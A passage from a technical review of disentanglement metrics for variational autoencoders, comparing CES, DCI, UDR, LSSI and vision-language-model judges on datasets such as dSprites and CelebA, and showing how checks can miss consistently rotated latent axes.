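| VAE | 0.100 | 8.2 | 0.132 | 0.669 | 22.8 | 0.464 |
| β-VAE | 0.305 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.805 | 18.8 | 0.220 |
| FactorVAE | 0.104 | 7.7 | 0.032 | 0.749 | 21.3 | 0.160 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.090 | 8.2 | 0.090 | 0.681 | 22.9 | 0.392 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.171 | 7.9 | 0.041 | 0.867 | 19.5 | 0.802 |
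| VQ-VAE | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.424 | 9.4 | 0.005 |

CES does not measure how much a model encodes. VQ-VAE, which replaces continuous latents with entries from a learned codebook, had the lowest reconstruction loss of the six models on dSprites but a CES near zero. Roy and colleagues conclude that interventions designed for continuous latents do not suit discrete codes.

Among the other models, those with lower CES tended to have higher DCI disentanglement, with correlations of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3D Shapes. Roy and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a stronger KL penalty suppresses some latents and makes the remaining ones specialise. But each correlation was computed from at most five averages. Roy and colleagues also gave all three parts of the KL term in β-TCVAE a weight of one, which turns its objective into that of the ordinary VAE. Two of the five models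 are therefore the same method, which explains their nearly identical CES.

A low CES is not a reliable sign of disentanglement either. The correlation was not significant on CelebA or SmallNORB, and pooling the datasets made it positive (0.53) because colour images produce larger pixel differences than black-and-white ones. Circuit modularity can also be misleading, even with labels. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-II had much higher circuit modularity than the ordinary VAE (0.68 against 0.24) but lower DCI disentanglement (0.07 against 0.10).

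### Swapping latents and naming the change

None of the label-free measures so far can identify what a latent represents. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) use a second model to do this in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*. Their benchmark covers video, audio and time series, where some factors stay constant and others change over time. For each trained model, they search for the group of latents that controls each factor.

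These checks match latents to factors in one of two ways. The first is to train a classifier to predict each factor from the latents and check which latents it relies on. This requires labels. The second is to swap a group of latents between two samples, decode the results and use a pretrained model to identify which factor changed. Repeating this many times shows which latents correspond to which factor. The pretrained model is normally a classifier trained on labelled data, so the second method usually still depends on labels, but at an earlier stage.

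For videos without labels, Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model compares pairs of samples to list factors, assigns values such as "black" or "brown" for hair colour, and then serves as the judge. On 100 samples of real face videos, its labels matched human annotations in 100 per cent of cases for sex, 92 per cent for background, 84 per cent for hair colour, 72 per cent for lighting and 63 per cent for shirt colour.

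Mistakes at that rate can look like side effects. If a swap left the shirt unchanged and the judge's errors on the two videos were independent, the judge would label the shirt correctly both times in only 40 per cent of cases ($0.63^2$). In practice, similar frames probably lead to similar mistakes, which would reduce false alarms.

On two synthetic datasets with easily visible factors, Sprites and 3D Shapes, ranking the methods with the vision-language model gave almost the same order as ranking them with true labels. On the real face videos, the best available model produced blurry results, and swapping a person's sex also changed the background.

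### When every run finds the same wrong axes

A check that works well on standard datasets may still miss a solution that is stable across runs but rotated relative to the true factors. For example, on the stretched cloud of dots, a VAE with a diagonal posterior should find horizontal and vertical position in every run, even if the programmer's two settings each moved the dot diagonally.

The room with a coloured wall and floor is a second case. Suppose each colour is a single brightness value, and every run learns the sum and difference of the two values instead of the values themselves. The table gives the expected result of each check, worked out from the check's definition.

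| Check | Needs factor labels? | Detects the wrong axes for the dots? | Detects them for wall and floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | No | No | No |
| Variation predictability | No | No | Possibly |
| LSSI from FVH-LT | No | No | Yes |
| Response matrix | No | No | No |
| Average CES | No | No | No |
| Swaps with a judge | Yes, or a judge that supplies them | Only if its list includes the programmer's settings | Yes, if its list includes both colours |

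UDR gives a perfect score in both cases because the runs agree. Duan and colleagues count it as an advantage that UDR accepts any description of the data that the runs agree on. But someone who wants a particular description cannot learn from UDR whether the model has found it.

The response matrix shows no side effects, since a good encoder recovers the rotated latents as easily as the intended ones. Average CES doesn't change either, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of the two latents' squared effects the same.

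Variation predictability cannot reveal the problem with the dots, because a network can easily tell a horizontal shift from a vertical one. With the wall and floor, the intended latents change only one region at a time, but the rotated ones always change both, so the network has to learn whether the two regions changed in the same direction. This is harder and may take more examples, which would lower the score.

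A judge can even rate the wrong answer above the right one. A vision-language model, for example, would probably list horizontal and vertical position as the factors of the dot images. It would then rate the VAE's latents as disentangled and the programmer's own settings as entangled.

LSSI clearly detects rotation of the wall and floor latents. Each intended latent affects one region, so the index is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each latent produces equal variance in both regions, so the index is 0. A rotation of 30 degrees splits the variance 75 to 25, which gives an index of 0.5. The index is less useful for the dots, because the intended and rotated pairs of latents both move the dot across many of the same pixels.

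LSSI succeeds on the wall and floor because it is higher when latents affect separate features, as the true factors happen to do here. When the true factors affect the same features, it can rank the wrong model higher. Suppose a table describes couples by their combined income and the difference between their two incomes, and the incomes are independent and vary equally. A model with one latent for each person's income has an index of 0, because each income affects both columns equally, while a model that copies the two columns has an index of 1.
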